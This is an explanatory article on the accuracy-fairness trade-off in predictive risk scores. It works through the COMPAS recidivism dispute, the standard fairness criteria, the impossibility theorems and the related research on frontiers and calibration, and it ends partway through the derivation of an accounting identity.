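# The accuracy-fairness trade-off in theory and in measurement

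## How accuracy and fairness are measured

The accuracy-fairness trade-off is the idea that a predictive model can treat groups of people more evenly only by being right less often. Such models estimate whether a person will repay a loan, drop out of school or commit another crime. They usually work from tabular data with one row per person, as in credit files and court records. Researchers have proved that the trade-off exists under stated conditions, but in many experiments on real records it was too small to matter. Researchers have used "accuracy", "fairness" and "trade-off" in several senses, and whether the two sets of results conflict depends a good deal on which senses each uses.

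### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the vocabulary took its present shape in an argument that began in 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation of a commercial tool called COMPAS. US courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to public records, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the resulting counts:

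| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

For each group, the table has four cells. True positives are people whom the tool flagged and who had a new arrest, and false positives are people whom it flagged but who did not. False negatives are people with a low score who had a new arrest, and true negatives are people with a low score who did not. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool missed. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded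 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe defended the score using the same table, read down the columns instead of along the rows. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so such a score indicated about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) distinguishes this reply from a second one, made by three researchers outside the company a few months after the investigation. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp compared arrest rates at each level of the score. The rates for white and Black defendants were 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. Later accounts often merge the two replies. For example, *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and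 Smola, 2026) reports that Northpointe called the score calibrated, which is closer to what Flores and colleagues showed.

Flores and colleagues also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. When they counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This cut the gap in percentage points by about half but raised the ratio between the rates from roughly two to nearly three, so whether the disparity narrowed depends on which measure is used. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs, so changing the cut-off does not remove the disparity.

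ProPublica's COMPAS file, which many later studies use as a test case, contains an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a full two-year follow-up, but had dropped the non-reoffenders from the same months. This raises the two-year reoffending rate in the file to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% under a consistent cut-off. It also inflates the percentages that Northpointe relied on, since those depend on how common reoffending is. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change.

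### Five fairness criteria

Let $Y=1$ if a person has the outcome and $Y=0$ if not, and let $G$ be the person's group, $A$ or $B$. A risk score $S$ is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the person's probability of the outcome. The model selects the person, written $\hat Y=1$, when $S$ is above a threshold $t$. Selection can be a burden, such as detention, or a benefit, such as a place on a support programme. A group's base rate, or prevalence, is the share of its members who have the outcome, $P(Y=1\mid G)$. In the Broward file it is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

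Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In each group, a classifier correctly selects 80% of the people who have the outcome and wrongly selects 20% of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| True positives | 400 | 240 |
| False negatives | 100 | 60 |
| False positives | 100 | 140 |
| True negatives | 400 | 560 |

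*Demographic parity*, also known as independence or statistical parity, requires the model to select both groups at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B).$$

The classifier fails demographic parity because it selects 500 people in group A and 380 in group B. A perfectly accurate classifier would also fail, since it would select 500 and 300. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make this one of their two main objections to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The other is that demographic parity allows a firm to select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match.

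Their alternative, *equalized odds* (or separation), compares only people with the same actual outcome. Both groups must have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=B)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

The invented classifier passes, since its rates are 80% and 20% in both groups. COMPAS fails, and that failure was ProPublica's complaint.

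*Recall parity*, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, keeps half of this condition. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects, and it must be equal:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,G=B).$$

Equal recall suits programmes that hand out help. If the outcome is a need, such as a high risk of leaving school, equal recall means people in need have the same chance of being reached whichever group they belong to.

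*Predictive parity* is the standard that Northpointe invoked. Among the people selected, the same share of each group must have the outcome:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,\,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,\,G=B).$$

Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are correct. For the invented classifier, it is 80% in group A (400 of 500) and 63% in group B (240 of 380), so predictive parity fails even though equalized odds holds exactly.

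*Calibration within groups* applies to the score, before anybody sets a threshold. Among people with a given score, the share who have the outcome must equal that score in each group:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=g)=s\quad\text{for every score } s \text{ and both groups } g.$$

Chouldechova's version is weaker and requires only that the share of people who reoffend at a given score be the same in both groups, whatever that share is. The stronger version, which requires the share to equal the score, cannot be applied to COMPAS because its scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities. Both versions belong to a family of criteria known as sufficiency, under which group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known.

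Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a score can satisfy the first without the second. Suppose a calibrated score has a selection threshold of 0.5, and the selected people mostly score 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. A given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in both groups, yet selected people in group A have the outcome far more often. A calibrated score can also be uninformative within groups. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B have the outcome, giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a decision-maker identify who within a group is at risk.

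Real models rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly, so studies report how far a model falls short. Some report the difference between the groups' rates and accept a gap up to a set tolerance, such as five percentage points. Others use a ratio. Under the "80% rule" in the US legal literature, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, there is a disparate impact when one group's selection rate is at most 0.8 times the other's. The invented classifier breaks both limits, with selection rates 12 points apart and a ratio of 0.76. The two measures can disagree when rates are low. If a small programme reaches 2% of the people in need in one group and 4% in the other, the gap is well inside a five-point tolerance, but people in need in the second group are twice as likely to be reached.

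### Three measures of accuracy

In the narrow sense, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The invented classifier decides correctly for 1,600 of 2,000 people, so its accuracy is 80%. This measure gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, which courts and hospitals seldom do.

Many public programmes have a fixed number of places, $k$, and offer them to the people with the highest scores. The relevant measure is then *precision among the k highest-scored*, the share of the $k$ people chosen who have the outcome. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, use this measure and point out that, for a given $k$ on a fixed dataset, it also determines recall and accuracy. A model that improves on one of these three measures therefore improves on all of them. In the invented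 case, suppose the 880 people selected are the 880 with the highest scores, and 640 of them have the outcome, a precision of 73%. Since 800 people have the outcome altogether, recall must be 640 of 800, and the errors must be the 240 people wrongly chosen plus the 160 missed.

*Mean squared error*, or the Brier score, judges the score itself:

$$\text{MSE}=\mathbb{E}\big[(S-Y)^2\big].$$

For someone who has the outcome, a score of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.16. At a threshold of 0.5, both scores lead to the same decision, so a change in the model can raise the mean squared error considerably without changing the share of correct decisions. A claim that a fairness constraint does not reduce accuracy may therefore be true for one measure of accuracy but false for another.

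### Two questions under one name

People use the word "trade-off" for two separate problems. One is whether several fairness criteria can hold together. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration within groups and a score-based form of equalized odds are incompatible unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Giving up accuracy would not let an agency satisfy both criteria, so the theorem does not measure how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

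The other problem is how much accuracy a model loses by satisfying a *single* criterion, which is always possible. Hardt and colleagues note, for example, that a model that selects nobody satisfies equalized odds. With the two groups of 1,000, that model is right about the 1,200 people who do not have the outcome, so its accuracy is 60%. The question is how much more accurate a model can be while keeping the error rates equal between the groups, and whether it is still less accurate than an unconstrained model.

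Whether a single fairness criterion reduces accuracy is a separate question from whether several criteria can be met together. An experiment showing that recall parity does not reduce accuracy, for example, does not contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because recall parity is only one criterion. The two questions can even have opposite answers. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) prove that for scores that are calibrated in the population as a whole, a lower mean squared error reduces the net total of violations across several criteria. They therefore call accuracy and fairness "complements", but accept that accuracy can conflict with any particular criterion.

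### What the cost is measured against

Measuring a loss of accuracy also requires a baseline. Theorists usually use the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, the most accurate decision rule possible given the available features and their true relation to the outcome. If 70% of applicants with a certain credit record repay, no rule can use that record to tell which of them will, so the most accurate rule predicts repayment for all of them. When accuracy is the share of correct decisions, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the outcome for everyone whose true probability of it exceeds one half. It still makes mistakes, and it changes when new features become available.

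The *fairness-accuracy frontier* extends this idea to constrained models. It is the curve that shows the highest accuracy attainable at each level of disparity:

$$F(d)=\max\{\text{accuracy of } h : \text{disparity of } h\le d\},$$

where $h$ ranges over all permitted decision rules. At the loose end, where any disparity is acceptable and any rule is permitted, the curve reaches the Bayes-optimal classifier. Tightening $d$ removes candidates, so accuracy on the frontier can stay level or fall and can never rise. A cost that a theorist measures along the frontier is zero or more by construction.

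Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, define the frontier somewhat differently. A single accuracy figure pools the two groups, so a large group's results can mask a small group's. They therefore record each group's error rate separately. Their frontier contains every attainable pair of error rates for which no other attainable pair has lower errors for both groups and a smaller gap between them. If the features are so uninformative about one group that it has the higher error even under the rule that is most accurate for it, part of the frontier consists of rules that narrow the gap by making predictions worse for both groups. The definition is simplest to apply when accuracy and fairness are measured with the same kind of error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends it to cases where the two are measured differently. For each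 rule, it uses both groups' errors and a separate measure of disparity.

An organisation that already uses a model can compare a constrained rule with that model, as well as with the best possible rule. Suppose the best possible rule for a lender is right 82% of the time, the best rule under equalized odds 80%, and the lender's current model 77%. The constrained rule is two points less accurate than the best possible rule but three points more accurate than the current model. A model in use may not lie on the frontier, and where several models are about equally accurate, its owner may have picked one with a needlessly large disparity. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a statistical test of whether some permitted alternative is more accurate for each group and also less unequal. They applied it to an algorithm that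 a hospital used to enrol patients in an intensive care-management programme, and found that the hospital could have reduced the disparity substantially with no loss of accuracy.

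## Why fairness criteria conflict when base rates differ

ProPublica and Northpointe drew opposite conclusions from the same table of counts, and neither had miscounted. Chouldechova explained how both could be right. For any such table, one equation links a group's base rate, precision, false positive rate and false negative rate. When two groups have different base rates, the other three figures generally cannot all be equal across the groups.

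### Precision and error rates

Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for precision, the positive predictive value. The classifier correctly selects $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ people and wrongly selects $N(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. Precision determines how many wrong selections there are for each correct one, namely $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. At a precision of 70%, for example, there are three false positives for every seven true positives. Therefore

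$$N(1-p)\,\text{FPR}=\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times Np(1-\text{FNR}),$$

and dividing both sides by $N(1-p)$ gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of the outcome in the group. Choosing a different model or threshold can change the other terms, but not this one. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to their odds.

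Suppose a classifier has a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both of the invented groups, whose base rates are 50% and 30%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| True positives | 350 | 210 |
| False positives | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Group A has more true positives, so at the same precision it also has more false positives. It also has fewer people without the outcome, which raises its false positive rate further. Lowering that rate to 12.9% at the same precision would raise group A's false negative rate from 30% to 70%, so the disparity would shift from false positives to false negatives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tests the identity on a calibrated score with the same base rates. The identity reproduced the false positive rates exactly,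 and the gap between the groups did not close at any threshold.

The identity also breaks down the COMPAS gap in false positive rates. In ProPublica's file, taken as it stands, the odds of a new arrest are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the Black false positive rate would be 1.63 times the white rate, but the actual ratio is 1.91. COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and only 52% of the white ones, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. This difference in recall comes partly from applying one cut-off to groups with different spreads of risk. COMPAS's slightly higher precision for Black defendants multiplies the ratio by 0.85. Still, the identity implies only that a tool with equal precision must have some imbalance in error rates, not this particular one.

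The conflict disappears when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *Data Governance* gives these as the only exceptions, which is a little too narrow. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the conflict also disappears for any classifier with no false positives, and for any with no true positives. For example, a classifier that never selects anyone wrongly but misses 30% of the people with the outcome in each group is far from perfect, yet it has equal precision and equal error rates across groups.

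### Calibration and average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for risk scores, before anyone applies a threshold. Their first condition is calibration within groups, and the other two concern average scores:

- *Balance for the negative class*: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

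The balance conditions extend the idea of equalized odds to scores. If a court's risk scores violate balance for the negative class, defendants who will not reoffend have higher average scores in one group than in the other. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. If ten people share a calibrated score of 0.7, their scores add up to seven, and on average seven of them have the outcome. Adding over all scores, the total score in a group equals the number of its members who have the outcome. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. Per person, then,

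$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

This is the equation of a line, and each group has its own. The two balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups, so the point $(x,y)$ must lie on both lines. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and any point on them satisfies both conditions. Giving everyone the common base rate as a score is one solution, but a useless one. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at $y=1$ and $x=0$, where everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. At any other point, the groups must differ in $x$, $y$ or both. For example, if the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, a calibrated score that averages 0.7 among people with the outcome in both groups must average 0.30 among people without it in group A and 0.13 in group B.

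More data would not resolve the conflict unless it made perfect prediction possible. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the scoring procedure already has the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features, and they allow it to assign scores partly at random. Their proof uses only the scores and the outcomes, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk from experience.

Neither proof involves accuracy. The classifier with equal precision and equal false negative rates classifies 1,520 of the 2,000 invented cases correctly, or 76%, while the earlier classifier, with error rates of 20% in both groups, classifies 80% correctly. Switching from predictive parity to equalized odds would raise accuracy in this case but lower it with other numbers, and the theorems are consistent with both. They also concern exact equality, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point counts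 as a violation just as a gap of twenty points does. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, but it establishes only that small violations require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

### Any two of the three criteria

When base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups conflict, even though demographic parity ignores outcomes. Matsui Smola and Smola give a compact proof of this. They apply demographic parity and equalized odds to the whole distribution of scores, which amounts to requiring equal rates at every threshold.

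Let $P_g$ be the distribution of scores in group $g$, and let $P_{1,g}$ and $P_{0,g}$ be the distributions among its members with and without the outcome. The overall distribution is a weighted average of those two, with the base rate as the weight: $P_g=p_gP_{1,g}+(1-p_g)P_{0,g}$. Subtracting group B from group A and rearranging gives

$$P_A-P_B=p_A\,(P_{1,A}-P_{1,B})+(1-p_A)(P_{0,A}-P_{0,B})+(p_A-p_B)(P_{1,B}-P_{0,B}).$$

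Demographic parity makes the left side zero, and equalized odds makes the two differences between groups on the right zero. The last bracket compares people with and without the outcome in group B, so it measures how well the score separates them. Matsui Smola and Smola call this difference the *predictive signal*. If both criteria hold, the equation reduces to $(p_A-p_B)(P_{1,B}-P_{0,B})=0$. Since the base rates differ, the signal must be zero.

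By the same algebra, when a yes-or-no decision has equal error rates across groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates times the difference between recall and the false positive rate. For the first invented classifier, the gap in selection rates is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 percentage points, which matches the counts of 500 and 380 people selected.

Calibration conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ, because a calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, and demographic parity requires those averages to be equal. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers the conflict between calibration and equalized odds, because equalized odds requires the same score distribution across groups among people with the same outcome, and therefore the same average score. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett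 start from this conflict and study relaxed forms of both criteria.

| Criteria required together | What is possible when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only a score unrelated to the outcome |
| Equalized odds and calibration within groups | Only a perfect score |
| Demographic parity and calibration within groups | No score at all |

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the first row with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. Of 6,000 applicants with long careers, a third repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 who have only recently started work. One of the paper's classifiers selects 30% of the people who repay and 30% of the people who don't, in both groups. It meets both statistical parity and equalized odds, but it is no better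 than a random draw at identifying who will repay.

Demographic parity is the only criterion that an auditor can check without knowing which applicants would have repaid their loans. Bargh and colleagues observe that many legal and professional frameworks rely on it for this reason, and they recommend comparing base rates first. When base rates differ between groups, a classifier that performs better than chance and selects from each group at the same rate must have unequal error rates, even if nobody has measured them.

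### Which criterion to keep

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend which condition to give up. If a score is not calibrated within groups, a judge who knows this has a reason to read the same score differently for Black and white defendants. If error rates differ, the burden of mistakes falls unevenly. Chouldechova calculates this burden for a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points and penalties that differ by twelve months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

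*Data Governance* ties the choice of fairness criterion to how the score is used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further review, and equal false positive rates for detention. Calibration matters most for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reach a similar position from moral philosophy. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which on their definition normally requires that a practice leave members of a group worse off than others. They describe a recommendation system whose uncalibrated scores leave one group worse off, and a decision-maker who uses uncalibrated scores without harming either group because the error rates are equal. If they are right, showing that fairness requires calibration in one case does not show that it does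 in another. Their argument depends on tying unfairness to being worse off, so someone who thinks unequal treatment can wrong people without harming them need not accept it.

### Longer lists of criteria

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, in general, no finite list of compatible criteria is enough to establish that a model is fair, so an institution can't solve the problem by adding criteria to its list. They call the result the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan about catching them all.

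Many criteria compare the average of some function of people's features between the groups. Demographic parity, for instance, compares the average of a function that is 1 for selected people and 0 for others. The proof represents each group's feature distribution as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, built so that different distributions always correspond to different points. Let $\delta$ be the vector from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion corresponds to a direction $v$ in the same space, and it holds when $\langle v,\delta\rangle=0$, that is, when $\delta$ has no component in that direction. Suppose every criterion on a list holds but the groups still differ. Then $\delta$ is not zero, and it is perpendicular to every direction on the list. The direction of $\delta$ itself is therefore a new criterion, and it fails:

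$$\Big\langle \frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\,\delta\Big\rangle=\lVert\delta\rVert>0.$$

Suppose a lender checks that its male and female applicants have the same average income and debt. Incomes may still be more spread out among men, and a rule that approves only applicants with very high incomes would then select more men. Checking the spread as well would leave other differences. Unlike the classical theorems, this result holds even when base rates are equal. Versions of it also cover calibration and criteria that condition on the outcome.

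The theorem counts as a "criterion" even comparisons that nobody would call a matter of fairness, so it is weaker than it may sound. If defendants in one group are slightly older, a comparison of average ages fails whatever the court does with the scores. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a given difference matters depends on the application. A finite list of criteria can also be enough for narrower questions. For example, equality on each of $d$ feature averages guarantees equality on every weighted sum of those features.

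Their measurements suggest that a modest number of criteria can cover most of the difference between real groups. They chose the criteria along which people's features varied most and measured how much of the squared distance between the groups remained. In the COMPAS data, two criteria reduced it to 10%. Reaching the same level took 12 criteria for men and women in the Adult data and 30 for white and non-white residents in California census records. The Adult data is a standard set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000.

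The same paper applies the pairwise conflict to *fair representation learning*, a family of methods that transform the features before anyone trains a model. The aim is to remove information about the group so that every model built on the new features is fair. If such features satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds while base rates differ, they carry no predictive signal. Partly fair features can carry some, up to a limit. For yes-or-no decisions the limit is, in each group,

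$$|\text{recall}-\text{FPR}|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{|p_A-p_B|},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the gap in selection rates and $\rho$ is the larger of the gaps in recall and in false positive rate. The first invented classifier lies exactly on this limit: its signal is 0.6, its selection gap is 0.12, its error rates are equal, and 0.12 divided by 0.2 is 0.6. If an agency allowed a total gap of only 0.05, the signal could be at most 0.25. One way to reach that figure is to keep the classifier's decision for a random 42% of people and reject everyone else, which lowers recall from 80% to 33%. The frontier is a straight line up to the most signal that any rule with exactly equal error rates can have, and random mixing of this kind reaches every point on it. Beyond that point the frontier bends, and its shape depends on the data.

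In tests on the three datasets, most existing methods for learning fair features fell well below the limit. None exceeded it, but this follows from the algebra and isn't evidence for the theorem. The more informative finding is that in all 30 combinations of a dataset and a random split, the best decision rule with exactly equal error rates had as much signal in the harder-to-predict group as any threshold rule could have there. Allowing the error rates to differ added signal only in the easier-to-predict group.

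### Calibration with one equal error rate

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues rules out satisfying calibration and both balance conditions together, but not calibration and just one of them. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that the latter is sometimes possible, though with a drawback few institutions would want to accept.

The first invented classifier can serve as an example once its decisions become a calibrated score. Give each person the share of people in the same group, with the same decision, who have the outcome. In group A, selected people score 0.80 and the others 0.20. In group B, selected people score 0.63 and the others 0.10. The averages are:

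| Average score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| People without the outcome | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Suppose nobody can find a better score for either group, and the agency wants people *with* the outcome to have equal average scores. It cannot raise group B's average of 0.52, so it must lower group A's 0.68 without breaking calibration. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information, replacing the score with group A's base rate, 0.5, for a random share $\alpha$ of the group. The score stays calibrated, and the average among people with the outcome falls in proportion to $\alpha$. To reach 0.52, the agency would have to discard what it knows about 86% of group A. The gap among people *without* the outcome would also widen from 0.12 to 0.27.

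Equal averages for people without the outcome are impossible. Group B's average would have to rise from 0.20 to 0.32, but the least informative calibrated score for group B gives everyone 0.3, so the average for its members without the outcome cannot exceed 0.3. Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle in the COMPAS data when they tried to equalize false positive rates in this sense.

Their two other tests turned out differently. For income in the Adult data, they could match the average scores of men and women with high incomes, but the gap in false positives grew. For heart disease, they compared middle-aged patients with older ones on a sum of both errors that counted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. The groups were already nearly equal on that sum, so the adjustment did little harm.

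Random withholding is crude, but Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can achieve better error rates. A calibrated score's position on its group's line determines both average errors, so another method could distribute the added errors differently within the group but could not reduce them. They also prove that the original impossibility returns if a second, different combination of errors must be equal too. They prefer collecting more data or better features for the group with the higher errors, which would reduce the gap without harming anyone.

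### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Each of these results applies all of its conditions to a single output, either the score or the decision. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) instead require the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates, with the same cut-off for both groups.

The score in the last example already satisfies both requirements. With a cut-off of 0.5, it selects people scoring 0.80 in group A and 0.63 in group B, the same people the original classifier selected. The error rates are therefore 20% in both groups, and the score is calibrated in both. This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because the average scores still differ. The error rates can match anyway because each decision depends only on which side of the cut-off a score falls.

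Reich and Vijaykumar prove when this is possible. A cut-off on some calibrated score can produce a given set of decisions if and only if, in each group, the outcome rate is at or above the cut-off among the people selected and below it among the rest. With a cut-off of 0.7, the invented classifier would fail this test because only 63% of the people it selects in group B have the outcome. A stricter cut-off or a wider gap in base rates therefore requires more informative features, and deleting features can make the combination impossible.

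Using a cut-off of 0.54 on the COMPAS data, Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They calculated error rates by counting decisions. Pleiss and colleagues had found calibration incompatible with equal false positive rates on the same data because they defined a false positive rate as an average score.

They also simulated a cautious lender with a US household survey, predicting from more than 1,800 features whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. Here they required only equal recall:

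| Method | Creditworthy people approved, more / less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| All features, no constraint | 79.5% / 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All features, equal recall and calibration | 72.7% / 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features removed, no constraint | 60.3% / 51.8% | 0.591 |

Requiring equal recall without calibration gave the same loss of 0.532, so also requiring calibration did not increase the loss. Removing the sensitive features, a common precaution, left both groups and the lender worse off than using the constrained score.

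The method cannot equalize precision, because Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions. Precision in the invented example stays as unequal as before. COMPAS as modified by Reich and Vijaykumar would meet ProPublica's standard and the one that Flores and colleagues used, but it would fail Northpointe's. Their procedure also assigns some scores partly at random. It is designed for a single cut-off or a narrow range of cut-offs, so the disparities could return if a court later adopted a different one.

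### When people respond to the classifier

Every argument so far treats base rates as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) examine cases in which people consider the classifier when choosing whether to engage in the behaviour it tries to detect, such as paying their taxes.

In their model, a person pays a private cost $c$ to comply. A favourable decision, such as being spared an audit, is worth $r$, which they call the *stakes*. Compliance raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate (recall), so a person complies when

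$$c\le r\,(\text{recall}-\text{FPR}).$$

A group's base rate is the share of its members who comply. The institution first equalises error rates across the groups by randomising some decisions. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each complies. With equal base rates and equal error rates, precision is equal too. Penn and Patty prove that suitable stakes always exist under mild assumptions. Their result is consistent with the classical theorems, which make an exception for equal base rates.

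Compliance may cost one group more across the board. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y would comply without any incentive, and the institution raises group Y to 50% by attaching stakes to its decisions about group Y but not to those about group X. Identical decisions then have different consequences for the two groups, and Penn and Patty prove that some difference of this kind is unavoidable whenever one group's costs are higher throughout. If costs are instead more spread out in one group, equal stakes can equalise compliance. In a second example, strong common incentives raise compliance from 50% and 16% to 84% in both groups. In a third, the only common stakes that equalise compliance penalise it, and it falls from 50% and 84% to 16% in both groups.

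Penn and Patty present the construction as a proof of what is possible and do not recommend it for any particular application. It works only if people know the rule in advance and can act on it. Taxpayers may meet these conditions, but a patient awaiting a diagnosis or a defendant whose criminal record is already complete does not.

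## How much conflict remains when small gaps are accepted

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, which few agencies require. An agency that tolerates gaps of a few percentage points needs to know how small it can make them. Elzayn and Goldin partly answer this with an equation that ties violations of several criteria to a single total, which depends on the score's accuracy and on how far the groups differ in their outcomes.

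### An accounting identity

The equation applies to any *globally calibrated* score, meaning that among all people with a given score, the share who have the outcome equals that score. Such a score can still be wrong for individual groups. Suppose equal numbers of people in groups A and B score 0.6, and 70% of those in A have the outcome but only 50% of those in B. Across both groups the share is 60%, which matches the score.

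Elzayn and Goldin measure two kinds of violation, each as group A's figure minus group B's:

- *Miscalibration* at a given score is the gap in outcome rates between the people in A and the people in B who have that score.
- *Imbalance* at a given outcome is the gap in average scores between the people in A and the people in B who have that outcome.

They add up each kind with weights. The weight of a score or an outcome is the share of the population that has it, multiplied by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of those people who belong to group A. A violation therefore counts for more when it affects many people and both groups are well represented among them. With $\delta_{\text{cal}}$ for total miscalibration and $\delta_{\text{bal}}$ for total imbalance, the identity for a yes-or-no outcome is

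$$\delta_{\text{cal}}+\delta_{\text{bal}}=\text{MSE}\times\big[P(A\mid Y=1)-P(A\mid Y=0)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between group A's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the *total unfairness budget*.

The proof uses the law of total covariance. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. By this law, it equals the average covariance among people who share a third characteristic, plus the covariance of the two quantities' averages across the values of that characteristic. $G$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. With the weights above, $\delta_{\text{cal}}$ is the average covariance of $Y$ and $G$ among people with the same score, and $\delta_{\text{bal}}$ is the average covariance of $S$ and $G$ among people with the same outcome.

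Splitting the covariance of outcome and group by score gives

$$\text{Cov}(Y,G)=\delta_{\text{cal}}+\text{Cov}(S,G),$$

because under global calibration the average outcome at each score is the score itself. Splitting the last term by outcome gives

$$\text{Cov}(S,G)=\delta_{\text{bal}}+(m_1-m_0)\,\text{Cov}(Y,G),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of people with and without the outcome. Together,

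$$\delta_{\text{cal}}+\delta_{\text{bal}}=\big[1-(m_1-m_0)\big]\,\text{Cov}(Y,G).$$

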